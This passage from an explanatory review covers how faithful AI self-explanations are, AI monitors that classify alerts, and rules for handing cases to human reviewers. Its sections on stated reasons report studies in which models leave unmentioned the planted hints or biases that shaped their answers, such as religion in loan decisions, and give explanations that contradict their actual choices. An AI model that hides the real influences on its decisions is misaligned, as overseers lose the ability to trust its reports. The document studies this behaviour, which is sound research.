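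CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether an edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the yes-or-no answer found by experiment. They did this with Qwen3-8B and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had run the investigations on itself.

They then tested both models on a task that was not in the training data. A user describes a quarrel and adds an opinion about who was at fault, and the model has to predict whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. Where the opinion mattered, Qwen3.5-397B answered yes in 0% of cases before training and only 11% afterwards, with no false alarms. On multiple-choice questions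 with a planted hint, the corresponding figure for Qwen3.5-397B rose from 19% to 45%.

Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including some from a different source of conversations. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same text. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and they made strong predictor models less accurate.

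This improvement need not involve introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B itself did. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found that training helped, but they found no consistent signs that the models had special access to their own workings. Frontier models without this training can mispredict their own behaviour in simple cases. When Zeng and colleagues added a misleading fact to a maths problem, it changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, yet the model predicted that its answer would stay the same.

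*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a different result. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate observer role. The observer scored 0.907 on average at detecting behaviour such as flattery and cheating, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without that training scored 0.828 just from reading the conversations, so the observer's lead may reflect poor monitoring by the two larger models rather than special access to its own conduct.

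If someone can run the edited prompt, the model doesn't have to predict how it would answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model sends the edited prompt to a copy of itself and reads the answer.

### Stated reasons and actual influences

In many experiments on stated reasons, researchers plant a hint in a question, select the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model mentions it. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss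 most of the acknowledgements. The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young found that three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

Models also fail to mention influences that researchers did not plant as hints. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair with identical figures, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

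Stated reasons can also include factors that often don't change the decision. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. He took cases where they had skipped the inspection and changed one detail at a time. Describing the evidence as a possible report instead of scattered records reversed 48 to 80% of the decisions, but the models mentioned this change in only 20 to 68% of their explanations. When he raised the stated probability of a problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned it but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez chose cases where an edit was likely to matter, so these figures don't show how often such mismatches occur in general.

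Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 models for yes/no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

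For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die instead of four women and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to its explanation.

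People can benefit from explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions more accurately after reading its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no benefit from untrained models' explanations of odd behaviour in long, open-ended prompts. They suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference. This seems likely, because Mayne and colleagues' questions list only a few facts about each person. An engineer could reasonably trust a model's explanation of why it refused an order more than its explanation of a strange mistake in a long script.

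### When experiments are costly or impossible

Editing a prompt and running a model 30 more times is easy. Testing an explanation of the payment service takes more work, but an engineer can build a copy of the service, give the fraud screen more database connections, and see whether the card check stops timing out.

When an AI explains its own diagnosis of a patient, a doctor can test the explanation as before by changing the age in the record and asking again. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed in one or two features, which avoids inventing patients who could not exist. The test can show why the model gave its diagnosis, but not why the patient is ill.

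If the AI attributes a patient's dizziness to a new drug, the doctor can stop the drug and see whether the dizziness goes away, but it might have gone away anyway. Stopping and restarting the drug several times would come closer to CHIVE's repeated runs, if the drug is safe to restart and the symptom comes and goes. Otherwise, the doctor can compare similar patients who did and did not take the drug, though the reasons for prescribing it may also explain any difference. A randomised trial avoids that problem, but it measures the average effect across many patients and may not show what made this patient dizzy.

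No one can rerun an economy with a different interest rate. But if an AI blames a fall in house building on a rate rise, economists can work out what else should follow, for instance that building fell most among firms with large debts, and check whether it did. This kind of test needs no intervention, so it transfers best to systems that can't be rerun. It is also weaker than an intervention, because an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong cause, as with the postcodes. Economists might discover the error only when a central bank cut rates and building did not recover.

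## How a classifier decides which cases to hand over

When an AI monitor sorts the payment service's alerts, the engineer sees only the ones it passes on, so the rule for passing them on matters about as much as the monitor's accuracy. Researchers say a model abstains when it withholds its answer on a case, and defers when it then passes the case to a person or another expert. The oldest rule uses only the cost of a review and the probability the model assigns to its best answer.

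### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in papers from 1957 and 1970. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the study of confidence thresholds back to them. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and a human review cost c, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If the model gives its top class a probability of p, then:

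expected cost of answering = 1 − p

cost of handing over = c

Handing over is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, which is the same as p being below 1 − c.

Suppose the shop loses £50 when the monitor misclassifies an alert, and an engineer's review costs £5. Then c is 5/50, or 0.1, and the monitor should hand over any alert whose top probability is below 90%.

| Alert | Model's probabilities | Expected cost of answering | Cost of review | Decision |
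|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bank offline 97%, network fault 2%, full disk 1% | 0.03 | 0.10 | Answer |
| B | Full disk 85%, bank offline 10%, network fault 5% | 0.15 | 0.10 | Hand over |
| C | Bank offline 48%, network fault 47%, full disk 5% | 0.52 | 0.10 | Hand over |

If a review cost £10, the threshold would drop to 80% and the monitor would answer B itself. Guessing at C would make sense only if a review cost more than £26.

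The rule assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose an alert is 97% likely to be harmless and 3% likely to be an attack, and missing an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Closing the alert then has an expected loss of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, so the alert should go to the engineer even though the top probability is well above 90%. In the general version of the rule, the classifier calculates the expected loss for each possible answer and hands the case over if even the smallest is greater than c.

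It also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If the monitor is right on only 80% of the alerts to which it assigns a 97% probability, the expected loss from answering A is really 0.2, and A should have gone to the engineer too.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers itself. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. If the model tends to be right more often when its confidence is higher, raising the threshold also lowers the error rate among the cases it still answers. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports this trade-off for a model that classifies breast tumours. The first two columns below come from that paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

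| Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases | Wrong answers per 100 cases | Model's accuracy on the cases it newly withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.7% | 21 | – |
| 70% | 88.6% | 8 | 56% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 3 | 75% |
| 30% | 96.2% | 1 | 90% |

The last column is the most useful for deciding when to stop handing over cases. The first 30 cases in every 100 are well worth a doctor's time, since the model would get 44% of them wrong. Going from 50% coverage to 30% sends the doctor another 20 cases, 18 of which the model would have got right. By Chow's rule, that step is worthwhile on average only if a mistake is more than ten times as bad as a review.

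At 70% coverage, the model makes 8 mistakes per 100 cases, and the doctor also makes some on the other 30.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps if, at every step, the model is no more accurate on the cases it drops than on those it keeps. This follows because accuracy on all the cases is a weighted average of accuracy on the two groups. If a monitor keeps 80 alerts at 95% accuracy and drops 20 at 60%, its accuracy over all 100 was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, and dropping the 20 raises it to 95%. If it had been more accurate on the 20 than on the 80, dropping them would have lowered its accuracy. Doku admits that the result is nearly obvious, but it is useful because a developer can check the condition on past cases before switching the system on.

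A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* describes drawing one by sorting the test cases from most to least certain, then computing the error rate for the first k cases at every k. Researchers often compare methods by the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

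### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier usually gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest measure of confidence is the highest of these probabilities, which Chow's rule uses.

Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has an equal share. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* sorts brain scans into four classes, and withholds its answer if the top probability is below 0.6 or the entropy is above 1.0. Suppose it gives one class 62%. If the remaining 38% all goes to one other class, the entropy is 0.66 and the model answers. If the 38% is spread evenly over the other three classes, the entropy is 1.08 and the model abstains.

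Developers can also train several versions of a model and measure how much they disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* averages the outputs of five versions to make a prediction, and uses the spread between them, along with entropy, to measure uncertainty. With a language model, developers can ask the same question repeatedly. If nine out of ten answers identify the database as the cause, the confidence score is 0.9. This multiplies the computation required, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Gemma misread the animation script in most of its responses, so this method would give the misreading a fairly high confidence score.

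A language model can also generate a number for its confidence. This takes little computation and works even when the developer has no access to the probabilities. But the number is generated text, and models' descriptions of their own behaviour can be very inaccurate, so it needs to be compared with results before anyone uses it as a probability.

Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its answer is right. A probe might detect signs of error that don't appear in the text. Training one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may not work on kinds of questions missing from that set.

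These scores can be combined. *DEGRE* (Hong, 2026) trains a small network to use a group of models' average confidence and disagreement to predict whether their joint answer is correct. Over twelve collections of medical images, this cut the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard group of models, without changing the underlying models.

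### Why calibration is not enough

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is its expected calibration error. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins according to confidence and averaging the gaps:

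ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say a monitor handles 100 alerts. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95% and it gets 90% right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 70% and it gets 75% right. The calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 percentage points.

A perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing which cases to hand over. If the monitor gives every alert a score of 80% and is right about 80% of them, its calibration error is zero, but the scores can't be used to pick out the 20% it gets wrong. A monitor that gives 99% to every alert it gets right and 97% to every alert it gets wrong is badly calibrated on its mistakes, yet its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A 90% threshold from Chow's rule would hand over none of its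 alerts, while a 98% threshold would hand over every mistake.

Separation limits how good any handover can be, and calibration determines whether a threshold calculated from costs is in the right place. Poor calibration is easier to fix, because a developer can rescale the probabilities using fresh labelled cases. Rescaling cannot improve separation if it leaves the cases in the same order.

The breast tumour model was poorly calibrated, with an error of about 17 points, but as it handed over more cases, its accuracy on the rest rose at every step.

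Lechuga López and colleagues found nearly the reverse in MedFuse, a model that uses chest X-rays and patient records to predict 25 conditions in intensive care. Its calibration error was low, averaging 2.08 points. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, was 0.739 on all patients. When the model withheld predictions on uncertain cases, its AUROC fell to an average of 0.705 across thresholds. Rescaling the probabilities lowered the calibration error to 1.97 but did not change the average AUROC.

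The paper attributes the problem to an imbalance that the average hides. The calibration error was 49.20 points among patients who had a condition, compared with 8.86 among those who did not. The paper treats this as severe miscalibration, but part of the error arises because the conditions are rare. If 7% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 7% probability of having it, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its probability is 93 points too low for every patient who has the disease. MedFuse's results for one group of upper respiratory diseases look much like this. Its error was 0.68 overall and 92.06 among patients who had one of the diseases, mostly because it was poor at separating them from patients who did not.

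If the model gives a sick patient an 8% chance of disease, an entropy rule treats the prediction as a confident "no" and leaves the case with the model, which puts the patient at risk. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC under abstention to 0.764, but also raised overall calibration error to 4.88, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

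### Abstaining on one condition at a time

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, and a model's uncertainty may be low for one and high for another. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) measured entropy separately for four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation (material filling the lung's air spaces).

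The researchers set each threshold using the entropies of X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They tried cut-offs between roughly the 75th and 95th percentiles and kept the one that gave the best AUROC while withholding, by default, no more than 25% of answers. In the PadChest collection, the threshold for an enlarged heart was 0.58, so the model abstained when its probability was between about 27% and 73%. In MIMIC-CXR, another collection, three of the four thresholds were 0.69. The highest possible entropy for a yes/no question is 0.693, so the model abstained on those conditions only when it was almost exactly undecided, which happened in 1 to 3% of cases.

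Across three collections and four conditions, AUROC rose in eight combinations and fell in four. The largest fall was for consolidation in the NIH collection, from 73.3% to 68.0%, even though the model withheld 43% of its answers. The researchers had set a limit of 25%, so the thresholds did not keep the workload within it.

A revised version, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), reports better results using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sick patients the model identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. At 70% coverage, balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four conditions in the NIH collection, which had the weakest results in the preprint. It also improved in the other two collections and when the researchers left a whole collection out of training. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear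 Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes what appears to be the same study, since published in *Scientific Reports*, but gives slightly higher gains of 0.07 to 0.09, which removed 25 to 36% of the balanced error. Some of the difference from the preprint may be due to the changes in measure and coverage.

At that setting, radiologists still have to judge 30% of the findings. When the model abstains by condition, they at least know which condition to check, and might look at an image only for consolidation. The preprint's rule for whole images was looser and rejected an image only if the model's confidence was low for all four conditions, so an image with one confident answer and three doubtful ones would have passed.

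### Conformal prediction sets

A model can also hand over a short list of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds the list so that it contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe the usual method:

1. Take l labelled cases that played no part in training, and choose how often the list may miss the right answer, say α = 0.1.
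2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (l + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 19 labelled alerts, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.85, the list for a new alert contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. Alert A from the earlier table gets the list "bank offline", alert B gets "full disk", and alert C gets both "bank offline" and "network fault". The monitor could answer A and B and pass C to the engineer with a full disk already ruled out. Chow's rule also handed over B because, unlike the conformal list, it accounts for how serious a mistake would be.

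The guarantee comes from counting. If the new alert comes from the same mix as the 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among them, so it lands in the lowest 18 at least 90% of the time. But that is an average over all alerts. The list might contain the right answer for 99% of full disks and only half of attacks. (In this literature, "coverage" means the 90%, not the share of cases a model answers.)

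Paat and Shen use these lists to decide which people to consult. Their method drops anyone whose first answer is not on the list. It also uses records of how often each person confuses one class with another to drop those who would probably be wrong, then combines the remaining answers. In simulations with real people's labels for images, it did better than either choosing people at random or favouring those who agreed with the majority. It needs everyone's first answer, so it improves accuracy but does not save anyone work. People must also choose from the list, so nobody can give the right class if the list omits it.

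### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

The shop's new digital wallet writes error messages that belong to none of the monitor's classes. To see why the monitor may still be confident, suppose the message shares some wording with old bank failures, and the raw scores are 6 for "bank offline", 1 for "network fault" and 0 for "full disk". The conversion to probabilities raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

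e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) = 403.4 / 407.1 ≈ 99%

Scores of −2, −7 and −8 would also give 99%, because the conversion uses only the differences between scores. Those scores could mean that every class fits badly and "bank offline" fits least badly, but the percentage doesn't show this.

Entropy can still help a little. The breast tumour researchers trained their model on four subtypes and tested it on a fifth, and average entropy doubled from 0.133 to 0.271. A prediction with an entropy of 0.271 is still confident, however, giving at least 92% probability to a single class. A threshold could use the difference between the two groups, but only if someone set it with unfamiliar tumours in mind.

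Disagreement among several models is often a better signal, since they are less likely to agree on an input unlike anything in their training data. Models that learned from the same examples can still share a mistake, though. A separate novelty check, which measures how far an input lies from the training data, would probably catch the wallet messages. It would also send the engineer harmless oddities, such as a familiar error in a new format.

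Thresholds can fail even when the classes stay the same. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* describes a pneumonia detector that Nazim-E-Alam trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou. He fixed the threshold at the level that caught 95% of cases there. On X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam, the model still ranked the children usefully, but its scores were no longer well calibrated and almost none reached the threshold. A threshold for handing cases over could fail in the same way, and the classifier might stop handing over cases without anyone noticing. A conformal list is no safer, because its guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones.

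### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, as derived above, assumes a reviewer who never errs. Real engineers make mistakes, and more on some alerts than on others. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, in which a model learns from a person's past answers when that person is likely to do better. If asking costs δ, the model should hand a case over when:

chance the person is right − δ > chance the model is right

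With δ = 0.1, three alerts might work out like this:

| Alert | Model right | Engineer right | Expected cost if the model answers | Expected cost of handing over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar timeout | 95% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.12 | Model answers |
| New message from a bank | 60% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Hand over |
| Corrupted log | 50% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.55 | Model answers |

Chow's rule would have handed over the corrupted log. Under the present rule, the model keeps it because the engineer would do little better. That is the right choice if the only options are the model's answer and the engineer's, though many engineers would want to hear about an alert that nobody can read. The present rule also relies on the person's past record, but people may judge a case differently when they know that a model has handed it over.

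To learn such a rule, the model needs a loss, a number for training to make as small as possible. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the standard one. In its simplest form, each training case adds:

- 1 if the model answers and is wrong
- 1 + δ if the model hands over and the person is wrong
- δ if the model hands over and the person is right

The loss covers both the answers and the decision to hand over, so training can adjust them together. A small model with limited capacity can trade accuracy on alerts the engineer handles well for accuracy on the rest. Mao describes a 2016 argument by Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri that putting a threshold on a finished model is generally suboptimal, unless the model is already the best possible one.

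Nobody can minimise this loss directly for the models people use in practice. A neural network learns through many small changes to its internal numbers, each of which should lower the loss slightly. But a small change usually leaves every decision the same, so this loss stays constant until a decision flips, and then it jumps. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

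Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed an influential method for training a classifier to hand over cases in 2020. Their classifier has an extra class, "hand over", and defers when that class scores highest. Training rewards the correct class on every case, and also rewards "hand over" whenever the person got the case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probability given to each class becomes proportional to how often that class is rewarded, so the classifier defers exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. Suppose the true chances of the three causes of an alert are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the engineer is right 80% of the time on such alerts. These four figures add up to 180%, so the classifier divides each by 1.8, giving the causes 33%, 17% and 6%, and "hand over" 44%.

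A badly chosen substitute can teach the wrong rule however much data there is. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a neat example. Two experts can each work with or without some extra information. The first costs 0.10 without it and 0.90 with it, and the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is clearly the first expert without the information. One natural substitute multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, and in effect it rates each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two costs:

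first expert: 2 × √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60

second expert: 2 × √(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40

It picks the second expert, because an expensive option that nobody would use has spoiled the first one's rating.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) set out what a good substitute loss should guarantee. One property, Bayes-consistency, means that as the substitute loss approaches its minimum, the real loss does too, provided the kind of model is unrestricted. Real models are always restricted, so the substitute should also have realizable consistency, which means that if some model of the available kind could achieve a real loss of zero, minimising the substitute should find such a model. The 2020 loss has the first property but not the second, as Mozannar and others showed in 2023.

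### Several experts, limited budgets and shifting data

The shop might be able to hand cases to a database engineer, a network engineer or a larger, slower AI model. Mao and colleagues give the classifier one extra class for each of these experts, with a penalty that can depend on the case and on how often that expert is wrong. They found substitutes with both guarantees for this setting.

Montreuil and colleagues also let the system choose what information the expert receives. A customer's purchase history might correct one expert's mistakes but add nothing to what another knows, so the best expert can change once the history is available. Since buying every piece of information for every training case would be expensive, they use one expert without extra information as a fixed reference. Suppose another expert, given the purchase history, is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets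 right and 60% of the cases the reference gets wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases like this one, the other expert's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Even training cases for which nobody bought the history help to estimate how often the reference is wrong. On two test collections, the version trained with all the information had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried.

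A limit on people's time changes the rule for handing over cases. Pugnana and colleagues prove that if a person can take at most a share β of the cases, the best policy is to hand over the share β where the person's help should reduce the loss most, leaving out any where it would not reduce the loss. An engineer who can review 30 alerts out of 1,000 should get the 30 with the largest expected improvement, which may not be the 30 where the classifier is least confident. The limit holds on average, so a threshold set to meet it could still send the engineer hundreds of alerts during a major failure.

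Training the classifier also takes experts' time. With three experts and 10,000 training cases, the standard method needs 30,000 expert answers to learn when each expert is right. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce this number by keeping a set of candidate rules that fit the data so far. For each case, their method picks one expert at random. The more the candidate rules differ about that expert, the more likely the method is to request the expert's answer. It matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries. The reduction applies only to training and doesn't limit how often the finished system hands cases over.

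All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and Doku's experiments show what can happen when they don't. One system predicted film ratings and used the number of earlier ratings to measure its confidence. That works when the main problem is a lack of data, as with a new user. But when Doku trained the system on older ratings and tested it on newer ones, raising the confidence threshold lowered accuracy at three points, as many as when the system abstained at random. A user with hundreds of old ratings may have changed taste. Using disagreement among several models, or information about how recent the ratings were, reduced the number of these failures from three to one or two.

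Doku also trained a classifier to spot exceptional cases, defined as those with unusually large errors. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data. What counted as exceptional had changed along with the data. A shop that replaces its banks' software every year would do better to test its handover rule on the most recent month of alerts than on a random sample of the whole year.

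### When both answers are wrong but the information is there

In learning to defer, the final answer always comes from either the model or the person alone. Pugnana and colleagues argue that this is wasteful when the two have different information, and they show it with a small example.

Suppose a patient has one of four equally common illnesses. The model reads the patient's vital signs, which come down to one binary feature, x₁. The doctor asks about the patient's history and learns another, x₂. Together they determine the illness:

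| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | Illness 0 | Illness 2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | Illness 1 | Illness 3 |

If x₁ is 0, the model can rule out illnesses 1 and 3, but it has to guess between 0 and 2, so it is right half the time. If x₂ is 0, the doctor has to guess between 0 and 1, and is also right half the time. Suppose both guess at random. If the model answers a share s of the patients and hands over the rest, accuracy is:

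s × ½ + (1 − s) × ½ = ½

No rule for handing over cases can improve on this. Even someone who somehow picked the right answer whenever either party had it would reach only 75%, because both guesses are wrong a quarter of the time.

A combined model that receives both x₁ and x₂ diagnoses every patient correctly. In the paper the doctor passes on x₂, but the doctor's guess would work equally well. Take a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, who has illness 1. Suppose a model that sees only x₁ guesses 3 and the doctor guesses 0. Both are wrong, but the doctor's guess shows that x₂ is 0, which leaves illnesses 0 and 1, and x₁ = 1 rules out illness 0.

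Pugnana and colleagues propose learning to ask as an alternative to learning to defer. The method trains an ordinary model, a second model that also takes the person's input, and a rule for when to ask for that input. Learning to defer is the special case in which the second model repeats the person's answer.

The gain from this depends on how little the two parties' knowledge overlaps. A doctor who could also read the vital signs would get every patient in the example right, so handing over would be enough. The gain also depends on the doctor guessing at random. If the doctor instead always preferred illness 0 to 1 and illness 2 to 3, the doctor would be right whenever x₁ was 0. A model could learn to hand over exactly those patients, which would raise overall accuracy to 75%.

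The evidence from real data is modest. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians, and simulated a doctor by drawing from those labels. When this doctor said only whether the patient was healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. Learning to ask was up to about 5% more accurate than learning to defer when the second model received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions.

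That largest gain came when the system asked for help on 90% of the images, and it beat both the doctor alone and the model alone only when it asked on at least 95%. The comparison also somewhat favours learning to ask, because the shares summarise the opinions of a whole panel, while learning to defer used one simulated doctor's verdict. Part of the improvement may therefore come from consulting more doctors.

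## How people judge the cases a machine declines

A rule for handing over cases compares the model's chance of being right with a person's, and developers usually estimate the person's chance from answers people gave while working alone. That estimate holds only if people judge a handed-over case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that most tests of deferral assume this. Researchers collect answers from people and from a model separately, then calculate how the two would have done together, so nobody in these tests receives a case that a machine has declined.

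An engineer who receives a case the monitor declined knows that the monitor couldn't classify it, and may also see its best guess. Either piece of information could change the engineer's answer.

### Photographs from the Serengeti

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test with camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set the camera off. A model sorted the pictures by whether they contained an animal and handed people the ones with scores in an uncertain middle range. At the setting the researchers chose, it handed over about 1% of pictures, which they estimated would cut a month's checking from 302 hours to 3.

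They then recruited 198 people online to each judge 80 of the pictures the model had handed over. The model's prediction was right for exactly half of the 80. Each picture came with no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the deferral message and the prediction. The percentages below show how often people were right. The two in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper.

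| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did better when they knew that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the deferral as a sign that the picture was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The researchers didn't measure how long people spent on each picture, so this is a guess.

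Showing people the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right, but when the model was wrong it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is below chance. The loss was larger than the gain because people and the model tend to find the same pictures difficult. Without any message, people agreed with the model on 69.6% of the pictures it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers than a wrong one.

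The half-and-half mix makes the harm look larger than it would be in use. Among all the pictures the model handed over, its prediction was right 57.7% of the time. If the two effects stayed the same size, the net loss would be:

0.423 × 8.7 − 0.577 × 5.1 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

On those figures the prediction does little harm, but it also gives no reason to show it.

The experiment doesn't quite test the assumption that people work as if no AI existed. Participants had practised with the model beforehand and saw its messages on three-quarters of the pictures, so even the pictures without a message were part of a task that involved an AI. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their particular results will hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

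### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Jabbour and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to work out why hospital patients were struggling to breathe. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them, or none.

Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients, the first three before any mention of AI. For the other six, a model gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". They also hid some correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden, because no real system could identify its own errors perfectly.

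These are the results for the conditions whose scores the researchers marked for hiding:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Conditions present but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

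The treatment figures come from a revised analysis, which also puts diagnostic accuracy slightly lower, at 63%, 53% and 62%.

Withholding the wrong scores brought clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost back to normal, but they missed more conditions than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and missed treatments from 31% to 42%, though only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

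Diagnostic accuracy barely changed because false diagnoses fell by about as much as missed ones rose. Clinicians had become more willing to conclude that a condition was absent. Unnecessary treatments stayed at about 40%, so they didn't offset the rise in missed treatments. Compared with showing clinicians the wrong scores, withholding those scores reduced unnecessary treatment but left missed treatments about as common. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

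The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for some of the rise. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong scores.

### Why silence can look like an all-clear

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Before they could continue, participants had to tick a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but people are used to warning systems that stay silent when nothing is wrong. An engineer who has spent years watching a dashboard on which only faults light up could easily assume that a row left blank by a different monitor is also fine.

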